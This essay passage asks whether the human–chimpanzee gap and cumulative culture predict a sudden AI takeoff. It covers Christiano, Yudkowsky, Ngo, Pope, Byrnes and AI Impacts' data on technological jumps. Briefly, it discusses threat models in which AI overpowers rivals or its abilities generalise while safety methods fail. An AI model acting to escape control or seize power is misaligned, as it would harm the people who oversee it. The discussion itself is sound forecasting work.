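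The threshold at one half follows almost directly from how the simulation works. If 60% of steps remove a skill and 40% add one, the group will run out of skills, whereas if the percentages are reversed, it gains one every five steps on average. Invention also had little chance to matter, because nobody in the simulation could invent a complicated skill from scratch. Lewis and Laland found that loss was still the most important factor when they varied all four rates independently, but they noted that there were no data on how accurately different species copy. Their model makes a cultural threshold plausible but doesn't show that humans are above it and chimpanzees below.

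Cumulative culture might also be hard to reach. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, it evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate, provided that most individuals already learned from others. When most of them learned alone, copying had to be almost perfect. An animal gains little from copying well if the others around it don't know much. This could explain why cumulative culture is so rare, even though it has been so useful to humans, the only species with a lot of it.

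### Animals that learn what they couldn't invent

One test of whether cumulative culture is uniquely human is whether other animals can learn things that are too difficult for them to discover on their own. Some researchers doubt that they can, and think apes reinvent each of their traditions, perhaps after noticing where others are feeding or which objects they use. Two experiments published in March 2024 tested this.

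*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a dispenser, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball inside, and push it shut. The chimpanzees had three months and plenty of balls, and they wanted the peanuts enough to break the lid off, but none of the 66 worked out how to use the drawer. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months, 14 others learned to use it, each after being close by for at least nine successful attempts. Another chimpanzee, Renate, was close by for 406 successful attempts and never learned.

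Bumblebees can do something similar. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar solution. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total without opening any. Even the researchers could teach bees the first step only by temporarily rewarding it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging alongside a trained bee for at most about 13 hours, with no reward for the first step.

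If bumblebees can learn what they couldn't invent, this ability can't be what separates humans from all other animals. But in both experiments, people designed the problem and trained the first animal to solve it. The animals passed on that solution, but none had to make an improvement that others could build on. It is also unclear whether the chimpanzees learned the whole sequence of actions or just that the balls and the drawer went together. Van Leeuwen says in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* that this is only one study, and that humans are much more inclined to learn from others, even copying actions that seem to serve no purpose.

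In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make*, an experimenter showed chimpanzees how to open a box by cutting a rope, then gave them progressively more information about the tools. The chimpanzees did not learn to make and use sharp stones, though having a human teacher may have made it harder.

Some evidence suggests that animals build on what others have learned. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigeons flew home in pairs. When the researchers kept replacing one member of the pair, the birds found efficient routes faster than fixed pairs or single birds did. Wild sheep also seem to improve their migrations over generations. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that bighorn sheep didn't migrate when people first moved them to new areas, but over several decades they travelled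 further and became better at reaching fresh grass. However, a single clever pigeon might have found the best route alone, and the sheep were improving at only one task. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for over 4,000 years, but the practice hasn't developed into anything else.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that other species have some cumulative culture. They compare human culture with animal cultures and two other ways of passing on changes: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how their genes work without changes to the genes themselves, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour influences its young. They conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human success. Morgan says in SciTechDaily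 that constraints halt the other systems, while human culture "never has to stop".

If they are right, the models of copying accuracy leave out the most important difference, because a species could copy very accurately and still run out of things to add. Their proposal is also a kind of threshold view, since a culture either has a limit or it doesn't. But we can observe only that human culture hasn't stopped growing so far. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* gives a reason it might stop: as a culture's knowledge grows, each generation has to spend longer learning it and has less time to add to it. *Complexity and technological evolution* also questions some of the usual evidence that human technology keeps becoming more complex. One often-cited study counted outstanding contributions to eleven academic fields, which measures how much people discovered,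 not how complex their tools were.

### Whether culture needs a special kind of mind

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding turns the argument about individuals and groups into an argument about thresholds. He thinks the large differences between humans and chimpanzees are symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. He calls both steps from zero to one, and thinks they happened mostly between early and modern humans, not between apes and early humans. The first *Homo sapiens* presumably could have learned physics, but had nobody to teach them. He attributes human success less to the individual brain than to what happened "between and around brains".

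One objection is that culture is useful only to a mind that can absorb it. A chimpanzee in a university library has access to the same books as a student but can't learn what they teach. Yudkowsky imagines connecting chimpanzees' brains so that they could pass skills directly to one another, and doubts that they would understand linear algebra even in a million years. If he is right, no number of chimpanzees could replace one human mathematician. The ability to learn a language also belongs to the individual, even though the language itself comes from a community.

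Vinding does not deny this. He lists the ability to learn language among the individual differences between humans and chimpanzees, along with a strong tendency to learn from others and to cooperate. The disagreement is about whether these abilities are part of a general improvement in thinking or a more specialised talent. The toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on physical tasks but much better on social ones, which is some evidence for a specialised talent. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* similarly credits chimpanzees with fairly good general and social skills, but suggests that they seriously lack cultural ones, such as imitation, teaching and language.

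Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, is puzzled that humans seem to have become able to reason generally and to support cultural evolution at about the same time. If these are separate abilities, he says, the coincidence needs an explanation, unless it turns out not to be a real coincidence. He also thinks the outsized contributions of individual scientists and inventors are a sign that individual reasoning matters.

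There are at least three possible answers to why the ability to learn from others and the ability to think of new possibilities seem to have appeared together. David Deutsch thinks they are the same ability, because to copy someone's behaviour well you have to work out what they are trying to do. Alternatively, each ability may have made the other more valuable. People who can consider more possibilities gain more from being told which one is right, and being able to think about what you are taught is more useful when there is more to learn. If so, we would expect the two abilities to develop together, perhaps over a very long time. Finally, we may have no way of telling whether they appeared together, because archaeologists infer both from the same objects. A complicated tool could be the work of one inventive person or of fifty generations who each changed it a little.

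The success of individual scientists is also hard to interpret, because it depends on both ability and inherited knowledge. Isaac Newton did far more for physics than his neighbours, but he had learned from the work of Galileo and Kepler, either directly or through other writers. Someone with the same brain 50,000 years earlier could not have written the *Principia*, and neither could most people who had read the same books as Newton.

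### Dividing the credit

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to better brains, since humans are also much more numerous and communicate much better. He compares this to working out how much of a portfolio's 20% growth in a year came from shares and how much from bonds. The more credit we give to writing and large populations for nuclear weapons, the less we can give to brain size and better algorithms.

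As with brain size and algorithms, however, the causes may multiply each other's effects. In the example of copied skills, if people became twice as likely to improve a skill and also passed it along chains twice as long, each chain would produce four times as many improvements. Yudkowsky recognises this problem and calls it a joint causal dependency.

The distinction still matters for predicting later gains. If most of the human advantage came from starting to accumulate knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain, because a species can go from having no cumulative culture to having some only once. Vinding makes the same point about science. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, but they can't discover it a second time. On this view, we shouldn't expect a somewhat better brain or machine to surpass us as we surpass chimpanzees.

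Yudkowsky suggests that we could be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it", because people share knowledge slowly and badly. If humans could transfer whole skills to each other and make thousands of copies of Einstein, speech might seem a very modest start.

Yudkowsky then gives the best objection to his own answer: sharing the first 1% of what people learn might be worth more than sharing all the rest. Perhaps a thousand people who share 1% of what they learn could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything could not outdo a hundred million who share 1%. Nobody knows whether sharing works like this. But he points out that if speech or writing had already brought most of the benefit, it would be odd for such large gains to follow printing.

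He is less impressed by the idea that humans gained generality in a single step and can already think about everything worth thinking about. Many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, so it seems unlikely that the human mind has reached the limit of generality. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some thresholds, but very sceptical that none are left.

Calling these steps "zero to one" also makes them seem more final than they are. Chimpanzees, pigeons and bees have a little of what Vinding says they lack. AI Impacts also leaves out steps from zero when it looks for discontinuities.

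### Machines that start with the culture

The cultural explanation suggests that language models may have already passed the step that mattered most for humans, and that their abilities might grow more smoothly than ours did. Early humans had to develop the ability to learn from a culture while they were also creating it. Being a good learner brought little benefit when there was little to learn, and culture couldn't accumulate without good learners. Once this changed, culture and the ability to learn from it could grow together very quickly. A language model trains on an enormous amount of human writing from the start, so it doesn't have to wait for a culture to develop, and its makers have a reason to improve its ability to use that writing at every stage.

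Vinding makes a related argument about AI takeoff. If we credit a better brain with what a long history of culture and technology produced, we will expect too much from a single improvement to a single machine. An AI as clever as a person would still, like a person, be only one contributor among many.

This argument assumes that reading about a culture is enough to inherit it. Much of what people know is never written down, such as how a mathematician decides which problems are promising, and they often learn it by having someone correct their attempts. A machine that learned from text alone might still have part of the step to take. It could also have access to the whole culture for years without being able to make full use of it, like the chimpanzee in the library, and then gain that ability fairly suddenly. The availability of human text makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

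Machines could also gain from culture in a way that humans can't. People have to relearn what their parents knew, which takes their first couple of decades and never works perfectly. A trained AI system is a file, and a copy of it has everything the original had learned. In the formula for the expected length of a chain, this is the case where *p* equals 1, and the chain has no limit. Copying would also avoid the long education that may eventually slow human culture down. If one system learned something useful and could pass it directly to a million others, machines might go through a change like the one humans went through when they began to talk.

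How much machines would gain from transferring skills directly depends on what limits progress. Books copy words almost perfectly, but people take years to understand them, so direct transfer would remove a serious bottleneck. It would not speed up experiments or make new ideas easier to find. The nearest precedent is printing, which made existing knowledge much cheaper to copy. But the Industrial Revolution came about three centuries after Gutenberg, and much else changed in between.

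## Whether the human case predicts anything about machines

Even if humans did cross a threshold, in their brains or in their culture, it takes a further argument to show that machines will cross one too. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, the usual argument is that our ancestors went from ape-like abilities to dominating the world in a geologically short time, so AI might advance just as abruptly.

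Some people base this argument on brain size. If developers doubled the computing power behind their systems every six months, they would match the roughly threefold difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains in less than ten months. This version assumes that extra computing power does for a machine what extra neurons did for our ancestors. It also assumes that the extra neurons accounted for most of the difference in intelligence, which even Yudkowsky doubts.

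### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano thinks the human case says little about AI, because developers are aiming at something that evolution wasn't. His argument, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection rewarded chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees. Skill at technology, science or building up a culture had little to do with that.
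2. Easy improvements in those skills could therefore go unused for millions of years, so a simple change to a chimpanzee might bring a large gain.
3. Once the skills began to pay, evolution could take up the easy improvements quickly.
4. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they adopt easy improvements in usefulness as soon as they find them.
5. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise fairly smoothly, even though human abilities did not.

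Typing speed works the same way. Someone who has never practised can double their speed in a month, while a professional typist has already made all the easy gains.

Evolution also doesn't select for skills because they would help an animal's distant descendants. It selects mostly among individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though groups that share knowledge can outcompete groups that don't. Christiano therefore regards human dominance as almost a fluke, a side effect of changes that evolution favoured for other reasons.

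He predicts from this, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), that the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee will look nothing like a chimpanzee, because its makers will have shaped it to be useful. He argues that such a system would almost certainly have been enough to overpower all rivals if introduced in 2018. He expects it won't have that effect when it arrives, because slightly weaker systems will already have transformed the world.

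Christiano calls this "slow takeoff". His test for it is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. The test has the advantage of being numerical, but *What role should evolutionary analogies play in* points out that a real break in economic growth can be hard to tell from noise.

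Christiano called the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument in detail in a written exchange. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution wasn't selecting for scientists, and that the path to general intelligence should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for it. But he thinks the human case is still evidence about minds. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes can also build nuclear power plants, he argues, and evolution can't have added many genes in the time available. He concludes that some fairly small change must take a mind from a chimpanzee's range of problems to ours, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

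This is a good argument that such a change is possible, but a weaker one that developers will meet it suddenly, because they might get most of the same abilities earlier by another route. Yudkowsky concedes that they had already found one. Systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, covered a very wide range of subjects by learning shallow patterns from huge amounts of text, which no animal ever did. But he expected the deeper kind of generality to appear before the shallow kind had transformed the economy.

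Yudkowsky also objects to the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology must have an only slightly smaller effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology, but they don't get 10% of the way to the Moon. Similarly, no earlier digital currency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replies that his claim is about what earlier systems could do, and that he has no strong view about how much of the technology they would contain. He argues that if some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do so in a month, and that one would have reached superintelligence first.

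They also disagreed about how far a single example should change anyone's mind. In the 2018 essay, Christiano argued that the human case is limited evidence because his explanation of it might be true. If intelligence comes in a step, we would certainly expect to see a jump in human evolution, but we might also see one if intelligence grows smoothly with effort, because evolution started selecting for it late. Suppose the chance of a jump under smooth growth is 50%. The jump is then twice as likely if intelligence comes in a step, so seeing it doubles the odds of a step. Someone who first gave the step a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the chance of a jump under smooth growth is only 10%, the odds rise tenfold, and the same person should move to 71%.

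Yudkowsky answered that theories designed to explain away an awkward fact often deserve a low probability. That is generally true, but Christiano's theory has some independent support. For example, dog breeders changed the size and temperament of their animals enormously in a short time once they began selecting for those traits. The theory would have more support if anyone had given a species a much wider range of abilities by breeding it for a few generations.

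The most useful part of the exchange concerns the moment when machines overtake people. Christiano expects AI to take over AI research at the point when it contributes about as much as human researchers do. Suppose people produce 100 units of progress a year, while AI's contribution doubles annually:

| Year | People | AI | Total | Increase on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 125 | – |
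| 2 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 67% |

In this scenario, AI overtakes people after year 3 without a sudden jump. Growth accelerates, but anyone following the figures could see it coming. Christiano says culture must likewise have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, not when culture was already infinitely faster.

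Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that was supposed to have happened. He also returned to the nuclear chain reaction, which a tiny change can push past its critical point. He noted that people went from mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. The AI equivalent might be a month. Both of them could be right, because a change can be smooth and still finish before anyone outside it has time to react.

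Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view was hard to test because it predicted a dramatic end but nothing unusual beforehand. Yudkowsky expected some early products to do well, but he thought regulation would keep AI from transforming the economy before that end. He said it already took about a day to design a vaccine and years to get permission to sell it. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, Christiano's economic test could fail even if AI's abilities grew smoothly.

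### Whether developers can overlook a simple improvement

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, splits Christiano's argument into two questions: whether some simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gives a 50% chance that the answer to the first is yes, and 30% for the second. Christiano's argument needs something like both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 15%, though Ngo doesn't combine them. The second question also sets a high standard, since developers could miss a few improvements without causing a large jump later.

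Ngo says these figures are very rough. The animal question depends on why other species lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and he considers three possible main reasons:

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without human-like general and social skills | 40% | Some abilities could become valuable quite suddenly |
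| Evolution did not directly select for the skills | 45% | Progress could be smooth, as Christiano expects |
| The skills are too complex to acquire without human-like general and social skills | 15% | New abilities could come quickly once AI has the prerequisites |

The idea that culture is of little use to most animals fits Lewis and Laland's results on copying accuracy, since a species that became better at remembering or paying attention might also start to copy well enough to benefit from culture. Ngo also mentions the theory that human brains grew to cope with larger social groups, which would have provided more people to learn from.

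Language may have been hard to evolve because using it takes at least two individuals. A speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener risks being lied to. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite the same problem, often starting among relatives. Ngo finds it odd that culture didn't start that way if it would have been even more useful. He still thinks this is the most likely of the three reasons, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of deliberate breeding.

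Whether the skills are too complex is harder to assess. Babies learn language remarkably well, and nobody knows whether that ability needed its own long evolution or came mostly from skills our ancestors already had.

In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make*, a discussion of his essay, Ngo asks whether evolution took a strange path through the possible minds, or whether small differences between minds have very unequal effects on how useful those minds are. If evolution took a strange path, many species today should be able to benefit from more culture without a larger brain or better social skills. The chimpanzees that learned from one another to use a peanut dispenser had some capacity for culture that they weren't fully using, but it doesn't follow that more of that capacity would have helped them in the wild.

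Even if evolution did miss something simple, AI developers may miss something simple too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticizing an early version of neural networks, many AI researchers dismissed the approach, which is now the basis of nearly all advanced AI. Ngo suspects that if we had never seen any animal learn from others, we would not have predicted that doing so would help chimpanzees enormously. Developers can take ideas from human intelligence, but they still don't understand how it works.

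Christiano can reply that the inventors of other technologies must have overlooked things too, yet sharp jumps in those technologies are rare. Ngo thinks AI may be different, because researchers choose only the broad design of a system and a training process determines the details.

Computing power therefore matters as well as ideas. Suppose a new idea adds a fixed amount to performance, say 10 points. It doubles the performance of a system that scores 10, but hardly improves one that scores 1,000, so steady growth in computing power will hide how unevenly human insights arrive. Now suppose the idea doubles whatever a system can already do. It adds 10 points if researchers find it when systems score 10, but 1,000 if they find it when systems score 1,000. Overlooking such an idea would then become more dangerous the longer the oversight lasted. Ngo tentatively guesses that AI was more like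 the first case when researchers built a lot of expert knowledge into their programs, and has since become more like the second.

Researchers also understand little of what goes on inside a trained network, which makes it easier to miss an important idea. And they may not be able to train for what they want. Next-word accuracy is much easier to measure than the quality of reasoning, so developers might train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow. Like evolution, they would then be getting abilities they hadn't directly selected for.

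This last point seems to me to be the most serious problem for Christiano, since his argument depends on developers selecting for usefulness.

 

Companies do test their systems before selling them and drop the ones that customers don't want, so usefulness still has some influence. Also, an animal has to do everything for itself to survive, whereas an AI system that is good at half of a job can be valuable if a person does the other half. Ngo accepts that this is a reason to expect the economic value of AI to grow smoothly even if its abilities don't.

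Ngo concludes that Christiano's argument is plausible but far from fully convincing. It moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He notes that even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than most people expect.

### Learning that outlives the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, explains the speed of human progress differently. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods for keeping it safe fail. People often cite human evolution to support this idea.

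Pope compares learning within a lifetime to evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In most species, nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies, but human culture passes some of it on to the next generation. Pope calculates that even if culture saves only one part in 10,000, it advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

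On this account, individual brains gradually got better at learning, and progress became faster because people found a way to keep what they had been learning all along. The exact numbers are guesses, since nobody knows how to compare a change in a brain with a change in a gene pool. But culture would still be 100 times faster if Pope's estimate were a thousand times too high.

AI developers use most of their computing power to train one large model. They don't train billions of small systems, delete them, and keep only a slight change to the design, so they don't waste learning on this scale. Researchers have also tried putting one learning process inside another. One well-known example used 10 to 40 times as much computing power for the inner process, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of it.

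Developers lose the benefit of earlier training when they train a new model from scratch. But if each model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one. If each uses three times as much, the figure is 50%. Reusing all that earlier training would help, but it could not make progress 100,000 times faster.

Pope concludes that human evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. He compares it to the case of a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn nothing from that case about the safety of their own cars.

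*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because we can nearly always find a difference in mechanism. Pope's reasoning is valid if his explanation of human progress is complete. But if we are only 80% sure of that explanation, evolution could still be somewhat informative.

Pope's explanation may be incomplete. Songbirds and bighorn sheep also pass on some of what they learn, yet their cultures haven't taken off. Pope could say that they pass on too little, but then we need to know why humans pass on so much more. Apes raised in human homes learned little, so at least part of the answer must lie in the brain. Pope's calculation can't show whether the relevant change to the brain was gradual.

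AI may also have a smaller bottleneck, because a model without long-term memory, such as GPT-5, loses most of what it works out during a task. But developers don't use billions of times more computing power to run their models than to train them, so there is far less lost learning to recover than there was in human evolution.

Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new data that teaches them useful skills, for instance by running biology experiments very quickly. He expects either one to cause a smaller jump than culture did, and thinks we should study them directly instead of comparing them with human history.

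### One algorithm behind every human skill

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience implies for AI safety, gave a reason, independent of how evolution works, to expect a sudden jump. He thinks the cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers, and starts life with very little knowledge. The instructions for building it have to fit into the fairly small human genome. Yet humans used this one design, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that someone will eventually find it.

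He doubted that language models had this core or would ever acquire it. He thought they get most of their ability from imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go. A system that learned as the brain does would lack this head start and would seem unimpressive until it could work things out for itself, by which point it would be close to surpassing people. He compared it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to skilled human level takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more.

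Once the new kind of AI did anything that seemed both impressive and relevant to AGI, he expected it to reach superintelligence within two years and with at most about 30 person-years of further research. He thought that training it might take a single gaming graphics card, and that it would not need to improve its own design to reach superintelligence.

Byrnes accepts that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative technologies, but he thinks they happen, and cites Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also asks people who expect slow progress what would cause the delay. They can argue that developers will already have used up any one source of improvement, but for progress to be slow, something has to be slow to improve, and he can't see what.

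Several researchers have replied that weaker versions would come first. The earliest working version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient and need a large data centre, long before a later version could run on one graphics card. One critic expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make its early versions useful sooner.

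A simple core can also take a long time to get right. The same critic says that someone could explain the essentials of modern language models in about 30 pages, but researchers took years to find them. Byrnes asks what would cause the delay, and one possible answer is inefficiency. The first versions might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain, and researchers might have to close that gap bit by bit.

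Evolution offers another reason to expect precursors. It can only build on changes that help right away, so if the brain's algorithm depends on 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared. A designer with half of them should have something that partly works. But engineers may not find them in the order that evolution did. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. One of the 20 innovations may also have been worth more than all the rest together.

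The history of Go programs supports both sides. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from its own games, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, with less than a threefold increase in computing. But earlier programs had taken years to advance through the range of human skill, and Byrnes's critic estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

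Others question whether the brain's algorithm is enough alone. A child needs years of attention from adults to become good at reasoning, and one critic knows of brilliant people with little schooling but none who grew up without human contact. Byrnes replies that deaf children in Nicaragua who had never been exposed to a grammatical language created one together, now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language. This shows that children can produce more than they receive. However, these children had each other, and creating a language is still far from creating a science.

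Byrnes gives a good reason to think that an efficient general learning algorithm exists, since brains run one. His argument that it will arrive suddenly is weaker, because it depends on language models not gaining much of the same ability first. More capable language models would leave the world less unprepared for whatever follows them.

### One case, and who observed it

Human evolution is a single example. Suppose we knew nothing about how often paths to general intelligence involve a step, and considered every frequency from never to always equally likely. Seeing one path with a step should then raise our estimate of the probability that the next has one from 1/2 to 2/3. Even this modest increase is justified only if AI development is the same kind of process as evolution, which Christiano and Pope deny.

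Ngo suggests other biological examples that might help, such as the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared in a geologically short time. He also considers species that spread rapidly after reaching a new continent, but thinks their surroundings changed more than their abilities did. None of these cases involves thinking, so they show at most that evolution sometimes produces abrupt results.

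Having few examples doesn't mean nothing unusual will happen. Yudkowsky imagines forecasters near the dawn of the hominids who study how high various species can fly, then estimate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere. From their records, they would have concluded that it was practically impossible. But they would have been right about every other species, and it is hard to know in advance which case will be the exception.

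We also can't infer from our own existence that general intelligence was easy for evolution to find, or that engineers will find it easily. Only a species with something like general intelligence can ask how it evolved, so everyone who asks lives on a planet where it appeared. This would be true whether it appeared on one in ten planets with complex animals or one in a billion.

This affects some arguments more than others. Our existence still proves that general intelligence is possible and that a brain of about 1.3 litres is enough for it. Fossils can also show how quickly brains grew. But the gap between us and other living species is less informative than it looks, because whichever species first became able to ask the question would probably be ahead of all the others, even if its abilities had grown gradually.

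Human history fits several explanations with different implications for AI. If evolution was late to select for the right skills, developers who select for them from the beginning may see no jump. If people suddenly became able to keep what they learned, machines would see a similar jump only if they had been losing a similarly large amount of what they learned. If a compact algorithm made the difference, machines could advance suddenly when someone discovers it. More than one of these explanations could be true, and a better account of what happened to our ancestors would still not establish which of the same conditions hold for AI.

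## How often technologies have advanced in jumps

Evolution produced general intelligence only once that we know of, but people have developed thousands of technologies and kept records of many of them. Someone who knew only that people were trying hard to improve AI could use those records to estimate how likely a sudden leap is.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 measures of progress in 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths. It measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

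*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 measures (32%). AI Impacts had earlier verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

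The true rate for technology in general is probably below 32%, because the researchers went looking for jumps and, as AI Impacts (2019) warns, the sample is likely to be heavily skewed towards them. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately looked at 50 technologies and found a plausible big discontinuity in 12. If closer checking confirmed a third of those, as he assumes in one calculation, the rate would be 8%.

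### What jumped, and by how much

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming steady percentage growth. If explosives had instead improved by the same amount every year, it would have equalled about three million years of progress.

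The size of a jump can also depend on the curve used to describe the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But those ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

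The record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, jumped in 1987. Many physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). A ceramic discovered in 1986 worked at around that temperature, and a year later a related one worked at over 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the jump was equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. Afterwards, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

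The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is more useful for thinking about general intelligence, because it shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner a few years later. Planes then got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross without landing. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so sixteen years of improvements in speed showed up in the record at once.

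Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted a similar jump in the speed of weapons. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, while the fastest plane in AI Impacts' record before the first such missile flew at 288 knots. It would be harder to predict such a jump for minds, since nobody knows which quantity corresponds to range or how much of it is enough.

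Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not cause a jump in progress against syphilis deaths in the United States, and the printing press seems mainly to have made book production grow faster. Neither of the two AI measures, chess ratings and errors in labelling images, jumped by ten years' worth of progress, though the researchers had only two earlier years of data on image labelling.

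Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others:

| Kind of measure | Number checked | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of lamps | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

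These figures include jumps that were not robust, and six performance measures are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, they fit Christiano's view that progress is smoothest on whatever people are mainly trying to improve. They also suggest how both sides could be partly right. If developers aim for usefulness, and generality is only one contributor to it, generality could jump while usefulness rises smoothly.

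### Reasons AI might be an exception

AI Impacts also considered whether general intelligence is unusually likely to bring a jump. One argument is that the first machine to have it might start at a high level on something that matters. Similarly, when the first roller coaster was built, the number of roller coasters rose from zero, and so did the most joy anyone had got from riding one.

AI Impacts replies that if something matters, people have usually already made progress towards it by other means. If a machine's new trait transformed the economy, it would also improve something like the ability to turn resources into profit. The jump would show up on that older and broader measure, where jumps are rare.

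The first transatlantic telegraph is a difficult case for this reply. Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross by ship. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. For short messages, that was equal to about 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, and people had wanted faster messages for centuries. So a new technology can start far above the earlier trend on a broad and important measure. But the cable failed after about a month, and a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

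Technologies differ in how good their first versions are. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, explained that Christiano thinks AI has already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight, in crude systems that changed little at the time. On this view, the systems that transform the world would come after years of investment, as airliners did. Yudkowsky doesn't think the first flight of general intelligence has happened yet, so he doesn't expect the early history of AI to show how powerful general intelligence will be.

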